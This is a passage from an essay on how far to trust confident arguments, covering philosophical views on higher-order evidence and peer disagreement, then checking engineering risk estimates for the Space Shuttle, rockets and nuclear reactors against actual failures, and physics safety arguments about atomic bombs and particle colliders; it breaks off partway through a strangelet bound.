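Calibrationists hold that Aisha's confidence should fall to 50%, to match her expected reliability. If pilots at her altitude were right 60% of the time, it should fall to 60%. Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, points out that the view also requires Aisha to estimate her reliability without relying on the reasoning in question. Otherwise a cocky pilot could grant that hypoxic pilots are often wrong, but argue that the fuel is sufficient and he concluded that it was, so he must be an exception. The view extends to logical proof. Ye, in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, quotes a case of Christensen's in which someone works on a logic puzzle and then hears that their coffee contained a drug that leaves people with a 50% chance of solving it.

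Expected reliability already includes the cases in which faulty reasoning happens to give the right answer, so adding a fallback probability to it would count those cases twice.

Schoenfield's own objection is about which conclusion should get the 60%. Suppose a hypoxic pilot concludes that there is enough fuel when the gauges show that there isn't. If the 60% goes to whatever the pilot concluded, people with independent grounds for thinking themselves reliable may be confident in almost anything they conclude, however badly they reasoned. If it goes to whatever the evidence supports, the pilot should be 60% confident that the fuel will run out, despite having just calculated that it won't. Schoenfield finds the first result implausible and sees no good motivation for the second. Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* accepts that the traditional view has difficulties and defends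 a revised one based on discounting the evidence.

On the opposing view, a correct argument supports its conclusion just as strongly whatever the reasoner learns about their own state of mind. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that if Aisha's readings entail that she has enough fuel, they still entail it after the warning. A rule to set the entailment aside would need another rule to cover the possibility that she is misapplying the first. Some philosophers conclude that Aisha should dismiss the warning altogether. Others, including Lasonen-Aarnio, think she should stay confident about the fuel while also believing that her evidence probably doesn't support that confidence.

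Sophie Horowitz has shown that the second position has strange results when it is applied repeatedly. If Aisha made many such flights, trusted her conclusion each time, and then compared her calculations with her beliefs about the fuel, the two would always agree, because the beliefs came from the calculations. She could then cite a perfect record as proof that altitude has no effect on her, even though she had never checked a fuel tank.

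The two sides are partly answering different questions. Lasonen-Aarnio is right that the warning does not change what the gauges show, and someone reading the same gauges on the ground can ignore the warning. But Aisha has to decide whether to fly on, and she can't tell whether she is one of the pilots who reasoned correctly. Someone assessing an abstract argument is usually in her position, because an argument with an unnoticed flaw feels just like a sound one. Unlike Aisha, though, they have time to check the argument or ask someone else to.

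### The case for extreme confidence

A similar dispute online concerned much smaller probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Infinite Certainty* argues that nobody should be absolutely certain even of simple arithmetic. In his view, someone who is 99.9999% sure of something should be able to make a million equally well-founded statements and be wrong about once. He admitted that he could not meet this standard with a million statements as authoritative as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world".

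A blogger called komponisto replied in *Advancing Certainty* (2010) that the test is misleading. At one statement every ten seconds, a million statements would take almost four months without sleep, and anyone would make mistakes from exhaustion, however good the evidence was. komponisto suggested instead imagining one's whole model of the world loaded into a computer that prints thousands of verdicts in a few seconds. komponisto also argued that a belief about the chance of the model being wrong needs reasons like any other belief. The failures of past scientists are a weak reason, on this view, because people now know what Lord Kelvin got wrong and can avoid it.

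The computer prevents errors from fatigue, but a mistake in the model would still affect every verdict that relied on it. The point about Kelvin is only partly right, because scientists of his day had also corrected their predecessors' mistakes. What matters is how often arguments have failed after people fixed all the errors they knew about. That rate may well have fallen, but komponisto gives no evidence that it is anywhere near one in a million.

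Commenters raised a different problem for Yudkowsky's test. If a lottery ticket has a one-in-100-million chance of winning, a person can say "this ticket will lose" about a million different tickets and probably be right every time. Others answered that each statement should have its own independent reasoning. Even then, the test is easier to pass than it sounds. Suppose a person makes a million statements, each supported by a separate argument, and a thousand of the arguments are flawed. If only one of the flawed arguments has a false conclusion, the person is wrong once in a million, as the test requires.

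Extreme confidence can therefore be reasonable when the conclusion would be extremely likely even without the argument. This is the strongest part of komponisto's case. Doubt about a safety argument is not evidence for any particular disaster, and someone who raises their estimate of a disaster's probability only because they feel uneasy gives an unsupported idea too much attention.

komponisto's other example works less well. Physicists can calculate the chance that a marble statue will wave its arm, and the result is so small that raising it to 1% to allow for human error would be absurd. A commenter agreed about the 1% but pointed out that anyone who did see a statue wave would suspect an elaborate prank, to which they might give odds of one in a million. The physicists' calculation could be correct about marble and still be wildly wrong as an estimate of the chance of seeing a statue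 wave.

### Deferring to other people

Disagreement is one of the most common forms of higher-order evidence. Knoks (2021), in *Conciliatory Reasoning, Self-Defeat, and Abstract Argumentation*, uses the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. In past disagreements, they have been right equally often. Tonight one gets $43 and the other $45. Neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake, so both should become much less sure. Philosophers call this the conciliatory view, and it follows from calibrationism.

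Gregory Lewis extends the reasoning to experts, a position known as epistemic modesty. Betting confidently against expert opinion makes sense only if a careful outsider can do better than the experts on many subjects and can reliably tell which subjects those are. Lewis doubts that outsiders can usually do this. They may still work on an idea that the experts reject, since it could lead to a discovery, but meanwhile they should believe what the experts believe.

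Modesty can make a group's opinions less informative. Suppose three people independently arrive at estimates of 80%, 40% and 40%, which average 53%. If the second person hears the first, moves to 60% and reports only that, the third will average 80%, 60% and 40% and get 60%, which counts the first person's opinion one and a half times. People can avoid this by reporting two figures, one for how the question looks to them and one for what they believe after allowing for everyone else's views.

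A harder problem is that experts may all have accepted the same bad argument, in which case an outsider who defers to them will be wrong too. A law student commenting on Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* had studied the American eugenics movement and found that nearly everyone involved had convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the US Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell*, only one justice dissented, and he gave no reasons.

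Alexander's essay defends a limited kind of deference. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct, and so did the replies to the rebuttals. He later read other cranks, who were just as persuasive but contradicted Velikovsky and one another. Most of these theories had to be false, so his feeling of being convinced was worthless as evidence in this field, and he decided to believe the professors of archaeology. By Bayes' rule, hearing a convincing argument should not change the odds if such an argument is as likely to turn up for a false conclusion as for a true one.

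Alexander applies this only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning elsewhere. He also sees a drawback, because people who never learn to distrust clever arguments, though more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, are the only ones who will notice when a basic and widely held belief is wrong.

### Doubting the discount itself

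The conciliatory view, that people should give way when their peers disagree with them, leads to a problem when a peer disagrees with the view itself. Knoks describes a person who holds this view and believes in free will, but has one friend who denies free will and another who rejects the conciliatory view. Under the conciliatory view, the person should abandon that view, and then there seems to be no reason to give way about free will either. Elga exempts the view from doubt because he thinks a person's most basic methods of forming beliefs have to support their own use. Christensen holds that people may have to follow the view even while they reasonably doubt it. Knoks reaches a similar answer with a formal model in which the person is no longer convinced of the conciliatory view but still gives way about free will. He argues that this looks less odd once belief is treated as a matter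 of degree.

Ord and colleagues use degrees of belief from the start, so they can give their own method partial weight rather than having to keep or abandon it. Even when they suppose a 90% chance that they are wrong, the estimate rises from the reported one in a billion to about one in ten million. A reader would have to be 99.9% sure that they are wrong to bring it back down to two in a billion, which is a very confident judgement about an abstract argument. The same method works for high probabilities. If discounting lowers a probability from 99.9% to 93%, a reader who gives the discount only a 10% chance of being right should settle on about 99.2%. The chance that the event does not happen is then about eight times what the original argument implied.

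The answer looks weaker if the reader repeats the doubt. If the reader also thinks there is a 90% chance that this last adjustment was a mistake and the report was right, the estimate falls from about 100 in a billion to 11 in a billion. Another round takes it to two in a billion, and one more to 1.1 in a billion, which is almost the report's figure. This is Hume's regress, except that it ends at the report's figure instead of at nothing.

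The argument works only because the reader assumes in every round that the error was trusting the report too little. A reader who is merely unsure about the 10% might think 1% and 19% equally likely to be the right value. The average is still 10%, so the estimate stays at one in ten million. A further correction needs its own evidence, as with Millican's equations.

Ord and colleagues also write that their method could mislead only if there were "a flaw in decision theory itself". This supports the averaging, but not the guesses that go into it. Their revised figure of one in a million depends on a fallback probability of one in a thousand. If the fallback were one in a billion, finding a flaw in the report would change nothing. When each guess gets some weight, the larger one dominates, since even a 10% chance that the fallback is one in a thousand raises the estimate to one in ten million.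 Adding a 1% chance that the fallback is one in two would raise it to at least five in a million, five times their figure. Whoever proposes the highest fallback therefore has the most influence on the result, and a reader should ask how they arrived at it before giving it even 1%.

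## How engineering risk estimates compared with actual failures

Engineers have estimated the risks of rockets and nuclear reactors for decades, and enough of both have failed that the estimates can be checked. In the best-documented cases, a new system was often three to ten times as dangerous as a careful analysis could have shown beforehand. Some official figures, based on much less analysis, were too low by a factor of thousands.

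### How a risk assessment builds its total

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) starts with a list of initiating events, such as a burst pipe or an earthquake. For each one, analysts draw an event tree, which branches according to whether each safety system works and shows the routes that lead to an accident. They use fault trees to work backwards from the failure of a system to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. They break these causes down until they reach basic events for which they have data, such as a valve sticking. They then multiply the probabilities along each route and add the results. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) reports that the assessment for Leibstadt, a Swiss nuclear plant, contains 21,730 basic events and 4,260 fault trees.

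The total leaves out any cause that nobody listed, the gap that the NRC calls completeness uncertainty. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, propose to include the missing causes explicitly:

P(total) = P(known) + P(unknown) − P(known) × P(unknown)

The last term avoids double-counting cases where both kinds of cause occur, and the formula assumes that the two are independent. A fault tree cannot supply P(unknown), but analysts can infer it from experience with similar systems. If a PRA gives a new rocket a 10% chance of failing and experience suggests 30%, unknown causes have a probability of about 22%. Such experience can be fairly firm evidence. Launcher failure rates have historically not fallen much below 1 in 200, so Everett and Dezfuli think a new design is unlikely to do better than 1 in 500, whatever its PRA shows.

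Even a very long list of accident scenarios can be incomplete. Wheatley and colleagues note that the NRC's models did not capture 30% of the significant near misses at American nuclear plants between 2000 and 2010.

Multiplying failure probabilities together understates the risk when the failures share a cause. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, describes a 1966 assessment in which General Electric gave its reactors a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per year. Three major subsystems would all have to fail, and the company expected each to fail once in a hundred years. The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had 13 backup diesel generators, and a tsunami in 2011 disabled 12 of them at once. If each generator had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of 12 failing would be about one in 100 billion.

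### The Space Shuttle

By the time the Space Shuttle first flew in 1981, people disagreed widely about its safety. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, quotes a newspaper report that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it closer to 1 in 100. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, list the contractors' estimates and the later assessments.

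| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers, early 1980s | 1 in 100,000 |
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA engineers, early 1980s | about 1 in 100 |
| SERA Inc., 1983 | about 1 in 35 |
| Limited PRA, 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| Unpublished analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Full PRAs, 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

The managers' figure is a poor test of risk assessment because it did not come from a risk assessment. Jones (2018) describes how NASA designed the Shuttle without risk analysis, assuming that good engineering would make it very safe. Wiggins relied on engineering judgement. SERA started from the Wiggins approach but relied more on failure data, and its estimate was at least ten times higher than the top of the Wiggins range.

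NASA later calculated what the risk had been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied the agency's latest PRA, which included 30 years of lessons, to the Shuttle as it stood at key points in its history, and put the risk for the first flight at 1 in 12. The newspaper report, which came out seven months before Hamlin's conference paper, gave 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights. Ejection seats probably explain the difference. The first four flights carried two astronauts with ejection seats, and *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) quotes scenarios from Hamlin's paper that count a loss only if the seats also fail to save the crew. With either figure, the engineers were too optimistic by a factor of about ten and the managers by a factor of about ten thousand.

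The flight record alone supports a weaker conclusion, because it gives no reason to reject the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. The Shuttle flew 135 times and NASA lost two, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 1,000, the most pessimistic end of the Wiggins range, it would have been just under 1%, and at the engineers' figure it would have been 39%. The case against the engineers' figure comes from Hamlin's reconstruction, which is itself the output of a model. A risk of 1 in 10 per flight over the first 25 flights implies two or three losses, and there was one. The chance of one loss or none at that risk is 27%, so the difference could easily be luck, but the reconstruction may also be somewhat too high.

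Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over those 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. Later, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the external fuel tank, and the extra debris that came loose raised the risk by about 80%. Changes after Columbia lowered it by about 35%.

Engineers knew before the fatal accidents that the O-rings, the seals in the booster joints, could fail in the cold, and that foam from the tank could damage the orbiter. They underestimated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had returned safely. Benjamin and colleagues distinguish such "underappreciated" risks from unknown ones.

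The Shuttle had unknown risks too. In September 1981, the four primary flight computers froze in a simulator while the crew of the second flight were practising an emergency landing in Spain after all three main engines had failed. The backup system took over. Orr traces the freeze to a software error that had also been on board for the first flight, but would have taken effect only if the third engine failed about a second after the second. More than 300 errors remained in the primary software when Challenger was lost, though most posed no danger to the crew.

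### What a good analysis could have known

Comparing an old estimate with the true risk doesn't show how much of the error came from poor analysis and how much from information that didn't exist at the time. Benjamin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the missing information. They used Hamlin's reconstruction as the total risk at each flight. To estimate the known part, meaning the risk a PRA could have included, they replaced the probabilities of a booster failure and a debris strike, the causes of the two accidents, with the much lower values NASA used after fixing both problems. The total was about five times the known part before the 25th flight, which was Challenger's last, and about three times the known part before the 87th.

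This is generous to the imaginary analyst, because the rest of the model also uses lessons from 30 years of flying. A real PRA in 1981 would presumably have missed more. But NASA assigned the early probabilities of the two accident causes after the accidents, which may have made the early risk look larger than it was.

Other rockets give a broader check. Benjamin and colleagues tabulated 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1998, whether or not they had a bad reputation. Of the 75 launches that were among a system's first five, 21 failed, or 28%, compared with about 7% of all launches. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) covers launches since 1980 and includes only developers with at least five earlier successes. Their new or heavily modified rockets failed on 15 of 151 first and second flights,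 or 10%. Experience evidently helps, but Cross and Vesely still find that an average rocket's first flight can be ten times as risky as a flight of the same rocket once it is mature.

These ratios show how much rockets improve, but not exactly how much analysts overlook, because some of the improvement comes from reducing known risks. Benjamin and colleagues tried to separate known from overlooked risks for three launcher families. They estimated that the initial risk from all causes was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya, three times for the American Atlas, and about equal to it for Delta. Delta's designers had started from an earlier rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

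They used these results to suggest how much to add to risk estimates for new systems. An addition of 4 means unknown and underappreciated causes contribute four times the known risk, so the total is five times the PRA's figure.

| Addition, as a multiple of the known risk | Circumstances | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses, with the risk no longer falling | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz after 125 flights |
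| about 1 | New system, familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost | Delta |
| about 2 | Moderate time pressure, with cost and schedule ranking at least equal to safety | Atlas |
| about 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety | Shuttle |
| up to 9 | New technology, extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule | Soyuz and Molniya |

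Benjamin and colleagues call an addition of 4 typical for complex systems with little or no operating experience. The evidence for that number is thin, and the range from 0 to 9 is more believable than any single value in it. Most of the rocket programmes never had a PRA, so the "known" risk had to come from the later failure record, and other researchers who analysed the same launches got initial failure rates both higher and lower. The Delta row lists an addition of 1, but its source gives a total equal to the known risk, which means an addition of 0. Data on military equipment and hydro-mechanical devices point to total risks of three and six times the known risk, but only on the assumption that better technology accounts for a factor of two.

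### Nuclear reactors

The first full-scale PRA was the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. It predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three accidents that melted a core, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate.

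Benjamin and colleagues think that only Fukushima came from a kind of risk the study had covered. At Three Mile Island, poor instruments in the control room misled the operators, and at Chernobyl the operators took actions that no risk analysis of the time considered. Counting Fukushima alone gives one accident per 15,000 reactor-years, close to the study's prediction. The prediction therefore seems to have been roughly right for the causes the study covered, but the study seems to have left out causes that mattered more.

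Three accidents are not many, though. If the prediction had been exactly right, there would still have been a 4% chance of three or more. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) point out in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* that the study also gave an upper bound of about one in 3,300. The observed rate falls within that bound, so a reader who used the whole range would have had less reason for surprise than one who remembered only the central figure.

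The size of the gap also depends on what counts as an accident. Raju counts eight, including partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent, France, in 1969 and 1980, another at Greifswald, East Germany, in 1989, and one accident for each of the three damaged reactors at Fukushima. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque use a longer list of partial meltdowns.

| Who counted | Core-damage accidents | Reactor-years per accident | Multiple of the 1975 prediction |
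|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | 5,000 | 4 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 5 | 3,000 | 7 |
| Raju, Fukushima as one | 6 | 2,500 | 8 |
| Raju, Fukushima as three | 8 | 1,900 | 10 |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque | 10 | 1,450 | 14 |

Raju argues that Fukushima has to count as three meltdowns, because all three reactors contributed to the total operating years. This is the right count for estimating how many reactors will melt down. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence that the estimates were wrong.

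How one counts matters much less for the figures the industry has published for newer designs. Officials at India's state nuclear operator put the chance of core damage in the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam at one in ten million per reactor-year. The French company Areva claimed about seven in ten million for its EPR, and the American company Westinghouse about five in ten million for its AP1000. The historical rate is 2,000 to 7,000 times the Kudankulam figure, depending on the count.

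Raju tested these claims with Bayes' rule. He began by treating all accident rates as equally likely, updated on the historical record, and calculated the probability that the true rate is as low as claimed. For Kudankulam, with Fukushima counted once, that probability was 4 × 10⁻²⁴. It rose to 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ when he allowed for the possibility that reactors had become steadily safer, by up to a factor of 50.

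Raju warns against reading such numbers as precise, but he goes too far in concluding that the record has ruled the claims out, even for newer reactors. A fifty-fold improvement on the historical rate is still about one accident per 100,000 reactor-years, a hundred times the Kudankulam figure, so the limit he chose for improvement largely determines his conclusion. His result is also an extreme probability that depends on a model, so it needs the same discount as the claims he disputes. Suppose there is a 1% chance that new designs differ too much from old ones for the record to apply and, if they do, a 10% chance that the Kudankulam figure is right. The claim then has a probability of at least one in 1,000, which is still low enough to make it a bad basis for policy.

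### Estimates that held up

The later Shuttle assessments came much closer to the actual failure rate than the early ones. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, calculated a risk of 1 in 85 per flight, with a range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. By then NASA had lost two Shuttles in 129 flights, or 1 in 65, and Hamlin and colleagues describe the two figures as consistent.

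The estimate agrees with the Shuttle's flight record, but so would many others, because two losses in 129 flights are compatible with any constant risk between roughly 1 in 20 and 1 in 500. The analysts also knew about both accidents when they built the model, and the Shuttle was safer in 2009 than during the early flights included in the record. The agreement shows that a probabilistic risk assessment can give a sensible answer once accidents have exposed the main causes it would otherwise have missed.

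Reactor estimates have also come closer to experience. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque fitted a model in which the accident rate falls over time, and got about one core melt per 31,000 reactor-years for 2011. A 2008 PRA-based estimate for American plants was one per 50,000. But the fitted rate is fragile, because including Fukushima more than tripled it.

Because accidents are rare, Wheatley and colleagues studied near misses. They assigned each one a probability of leading to core damage, added these up, and divided by the years of operation. Ten near misses with a 1% chance each, over 1,000 reactor-years, would give a rate of one in 10,000 per reactor-year. For American reactors, they found that the rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to a level that supports current PRA figures of less than one in 10,000 and perhaps as low as one in 100,000. The probabilities for individual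 near misses come from PRA models, so the method can't fully check those models. But it uses many more events than a handful of meltdowns, and it is the best evidence here that a mature industry's estimates need only a small correction.

For rockets, Benjamin and colleagues found that the total risk typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed each hidden fault that appeared. The amount they suggest adding to a risk estimate therefore drops to zero after 125 flights. Estimates thus tend to be most accurate for systems with a long record, but people need estimates least for those systems.

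### Estimates that became famous by failing

The managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 is well known because Challenger exploded, and Boeing's estimate for its 787 batteries is known for a similar reason. Boeing expected the batteries to vent smoke once in ten million flight hours, but Raju notes that this happened twice in the first 52,000, almost 400 times the predicted rate. Few people write about risk estimates for machines that never failed, and estimates that were too pessimistic also get little attention. One made during the Apollo programme predicted that 30 astronauts would die for every three who returned safely, but none died in space.

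The bias is especially strong for very small probabilities. Suppose engineers publish risk estimates for 1,000 systems, each putting the annual chance of an accident at one in a million. 990 of the estimates are correct, but the true risk for the other ten systems is 1 in 100. Over ten years, those ten systems will have about one accident in total, while there is only a 1% chance of any accident among the other 990. Someone who studied the accidents would find that the estimate was wrong by a factor of 10,000 nearly every time, although 99% of the estimates were right.

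Lists of notorious failures therefore don't show how often estimates fail, though they can still help show where most of the risk is. In the same example, the average risk across all 1,000 systems is about one in 10,000 a year, a hundred times the published figure, and almost all of it comes from the ten systems with bad estimates. Someone who can't tell which estimates are bad should use the average.

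The launcher table and the reactor record suffer less from this problem because the launchers were not chosen for their failures, and the reactor figures use the operating years of the whole world fleet, including plants that never had an accident. The 1975 study is the natural one to test because it was the first of its kind. But the launcher table contains no predictions, and the reactor comparison rests on a single study. A proper test would collect every PRA completed before its system began operating and track how often each system failed. Even that could not test the smallest estimates. At one core melt per ten million reactor-years, a fleet of 433 reactors would have to run for about 23,000 years to expect a single accident.

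### Multiplying the risk or adding a floor

Benjamin and colleagues correct an estimate by multiplying it. The floor derived earlier instead adds the chance that the argument is flawed times the fallback probability, whatever the argument's own figure. The two corrections give very different results when the stated risk is small. The table compares multiplying the risk by five, which corresponds to a typical addition of 4, with the floor for a 1% chance of a flaw and a fallback probability of 1 in 100.

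| Stated risk | Multiplied by five | With the floor added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 200,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 200 million | about 1 in 10,000 |

Benjamin and colleagues multiply because fixing a known problem often reduces unknown ones too. After Columbia, for example, astronauts began inspecting the Shuttle in orbit for foam damage, which also protected them against damage from tiny meteoroids. If measures like this have made the known risk low, the unknown risk is probably low too. The reasoning fails when the figure is low for a narrower reason, such as a redesign that removes one fault or a calculation that treats 13 generators as independent.

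The multipliers also come from systems with known risks between a few per cent and one in 20,000, and the record does not show that they apply to risks of one in a million. Benjamin and colleagues restrict them to estimates from a full PRA that agree with experience of similar systems. The managers' Shuttle figure would not have qualified. Multiplying it by ten, the largest of these multipliers, gives 1 in 10,000, which is still about 800 times too low.

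Cross and Vesely use a formula that adds instead:

p = (1 − f) × p₀ + f × pₑ

Here p₀ is the PRA's estimate, pₑ is the failure rate of similar rockets on their early flights, and f is the weight engineers give to the early rate. A rocket with no relevant history or special testing gets an f of 1, while a fully mature one gets 0. This formula has the same form as the basic one for the overall probability, with f in place of P(¬A) and pₑ as the fallback probability. Unlike most people who need to discount an argument, rocket engineers can measure the fallback probability, which is about 1 in 10 for new rockets from experienced developers.

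The weight f is still a judgement, but the formula shows how small it must be to support a very low risk estimate. Suppose the PRA for a new rocket gives a risk of one in a million. In one of Cross and Vesely's examples, upper-stage engines with a good history on other rockets get an f of 0.12. Using that weight for the whole rocket would give a risk of 1.2%. To keep the second term down to one in a million, the engineers would have to justify an f of one in 100,000, which means being nearly certain that the new rocket has none of the usual early faults.

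An estimate may need both corrections, because the multiplier allows for causes missing from an otherwise sound model and the floor allows for the model being wrong altogether. With the values in the table, the two together raise a stated risk of 1 in a million to about 105 in a million, and increasing the multiplier from five to ten would raise it only to about 110 in a million. For a stated risk of 1 in 100, nearly all of the correction comes from the multiplier.

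## Physics calculations about bombs and particle colliders

Physicists who ask whether an experiment might destroy the Earth must rely on argument, because they have no record of failures to compare their estimates with, as rocket and reactor engineers do. The best-known cases involve leading experts who had strong reasons to get the answer right. The experiments did not destroy the Earth, but critics found flaws in several of the arguments for their safety.

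### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might set off runaway fusion in the air and burn up the planet. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, was among the physicists who examined the idea and rejected it, as Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts. Teller and two colleagues set out the reasoning in a 1946 report. Fusion can spread only if the burning region gains energy from the reactions faster than it loses it as radiation. According to the report's summary, quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the losses exceed the gains at any temperature.

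The report gave no probability. It acknowledged that burning might spread in some more complicated way, and it recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The best-known figure comes from a 1959 magazine interview, in which Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said he would have stopped the bomb test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million. He reportedly added that the calculated chance was slightly lower. With a world population of about 2.3 billion, that threshold amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

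Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce such a number. He asked Bethe, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". The figure is therefore useless for judging how reliable such calculations are, but the conclusion has held up. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, calculated that no explosion could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. The oceans would burn only if they contained 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb of 20 million megatons started the reaction.

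### Two failures with the wrong explanations

Predicting a bomb's yield requires an actual value, whereas the ignition argument only had to show which of two quantities was larger. American physicists badly underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo test, held at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. They expected about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, but the bomb released 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, as Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* describes, and one of the fishermen died.

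Ord and colleagues use Bravo as their main example of a model failure. They say, as many histories do, that the designers left out lithium-7 reactions that supplied most of the energy. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, show that this explanation is false. It was plausible because physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. Between March and July 1954, they raised their estimate of how readily it produces tritium, a fusion fuel, more than sixfold. But when Los Alamos and Livermore each simulated the test with their own modern computer codes, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. Bates and Chadwick suspect other faults in the original calculation, perhaps in how it described materials under extreme pressure, and say the real cause may never be fully understood.

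Bravo is still a clear case of argument failure, since the yield was almost twice the top of the predicted range. But nobody can say whether the fault lay in the theory, the model or the calculations. For decades, the wrong explanation appeared even in internal Los Alamos documents, and anyone who used it to make the next prediction more reliable would have been correcting the wrong thing.

Lord Kelvin also miscalculated the age of the Earth. *Kelvin, Perry and the age of the earth*, an American Scientist article, gives his first estimate as 24 million to 400 million years. The true age, about 4.5 billion years, is eleven times the upper end of that wide range. Ord and colleagues call this a failure of theory because nobody yet knew about radioactive heat. The article argues that the error came instead from Kelvin's assumption that heat moved through a solid Earth by conduction alone. Under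 that assumption, the outer layers cool steadily and temperature rises less steeply with depth as the planet ages, so Kelvin took the steep rise measured by miners as a sign that the Earth was young. But if the interior flows, it keeps bringing heat up to the outer layers, and the rise stays steep for far longer.

John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, pointed this out in 1895, before anyone had discovered radioactivity. By assuming a thin crust over a well-stirred interior, he got an age of two or three billion years, according to Lienhard. Kelvin dismissed the idea. Kelvin's mistake was in his model, and Perry found it using physics already known. A reader in 1895 therefore had a specific reason to doubt the estimate, beyond the general possibility of undiscovered physics.

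### The cosmic-ray argument

Particle colliders smash beams of particles together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), and in 2008 the European laboratory CERN was completing the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Critics feared three disasters. A collision might shift empty space into a lower-energy state, a change called vacuum decay, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A collision might also create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which could turn ordinary matter into more of itself. Or it might create a microscopic black hole that swallowed the Earth.

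The standard reply is that cosmic rays have long struck the Earth with more energy than a collider can produce, without destroying it. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), CERN's official assessment, estimates that more than 3 × 10²² sufficiently energetic cosmic rays have hit the Earth since it formed. About 10¹⁷ collisions would occur in each of the LHC's two main detectors, so the Earth has been through the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes.

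Surviving that many trials does not prove that each one is safe. Even if a single programme had a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the planet, the Earth would have had a 37% chance of surviving them all. With 6.5 billion people alive in 2008, such a risk means 65,000 expected deaths. Larger targets give stronger evidence. By the same estimate, the Sun has been through the equivalent of about a billion LHC programmes, and the stars of the visible universe about 10³¹.

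*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* records that some online commenters used reasoning like this to put the chance of an LHC disaster as low as one in 10²⁵. That assumes cosmic rays and colliders produce the same results, but their products move at different speeds. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so anything it creates keeps moving at close to the speed of light. A fast strangelet would probably break up when it hit a nucleus, and a fast black hole without electric charge could pass straight through the Earth. Collider beams meet head-on and can leave their products nearly stationary, so a dangerous product could stay in the Earth.

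### A bound of two in a billion

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to close this loophole for strangelets. They looked for natural collisions that also leave slow products, and found them where two cosmic rays meet head-on in space. In outline, the argument runs:

1. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions between gold nuclei a year. Let p be the chance that one of them makes a slow, dangerous strangelet.
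2. Cosmic rays include lead nuclei, which are similar to gold. Measurements of iron nuclei give an estimate of how many there are, and so of how often two with nearly equal energy collide head-on.
3. Over ten billion years, these collisions would leave about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets in the gas that forms a star like the Sun.
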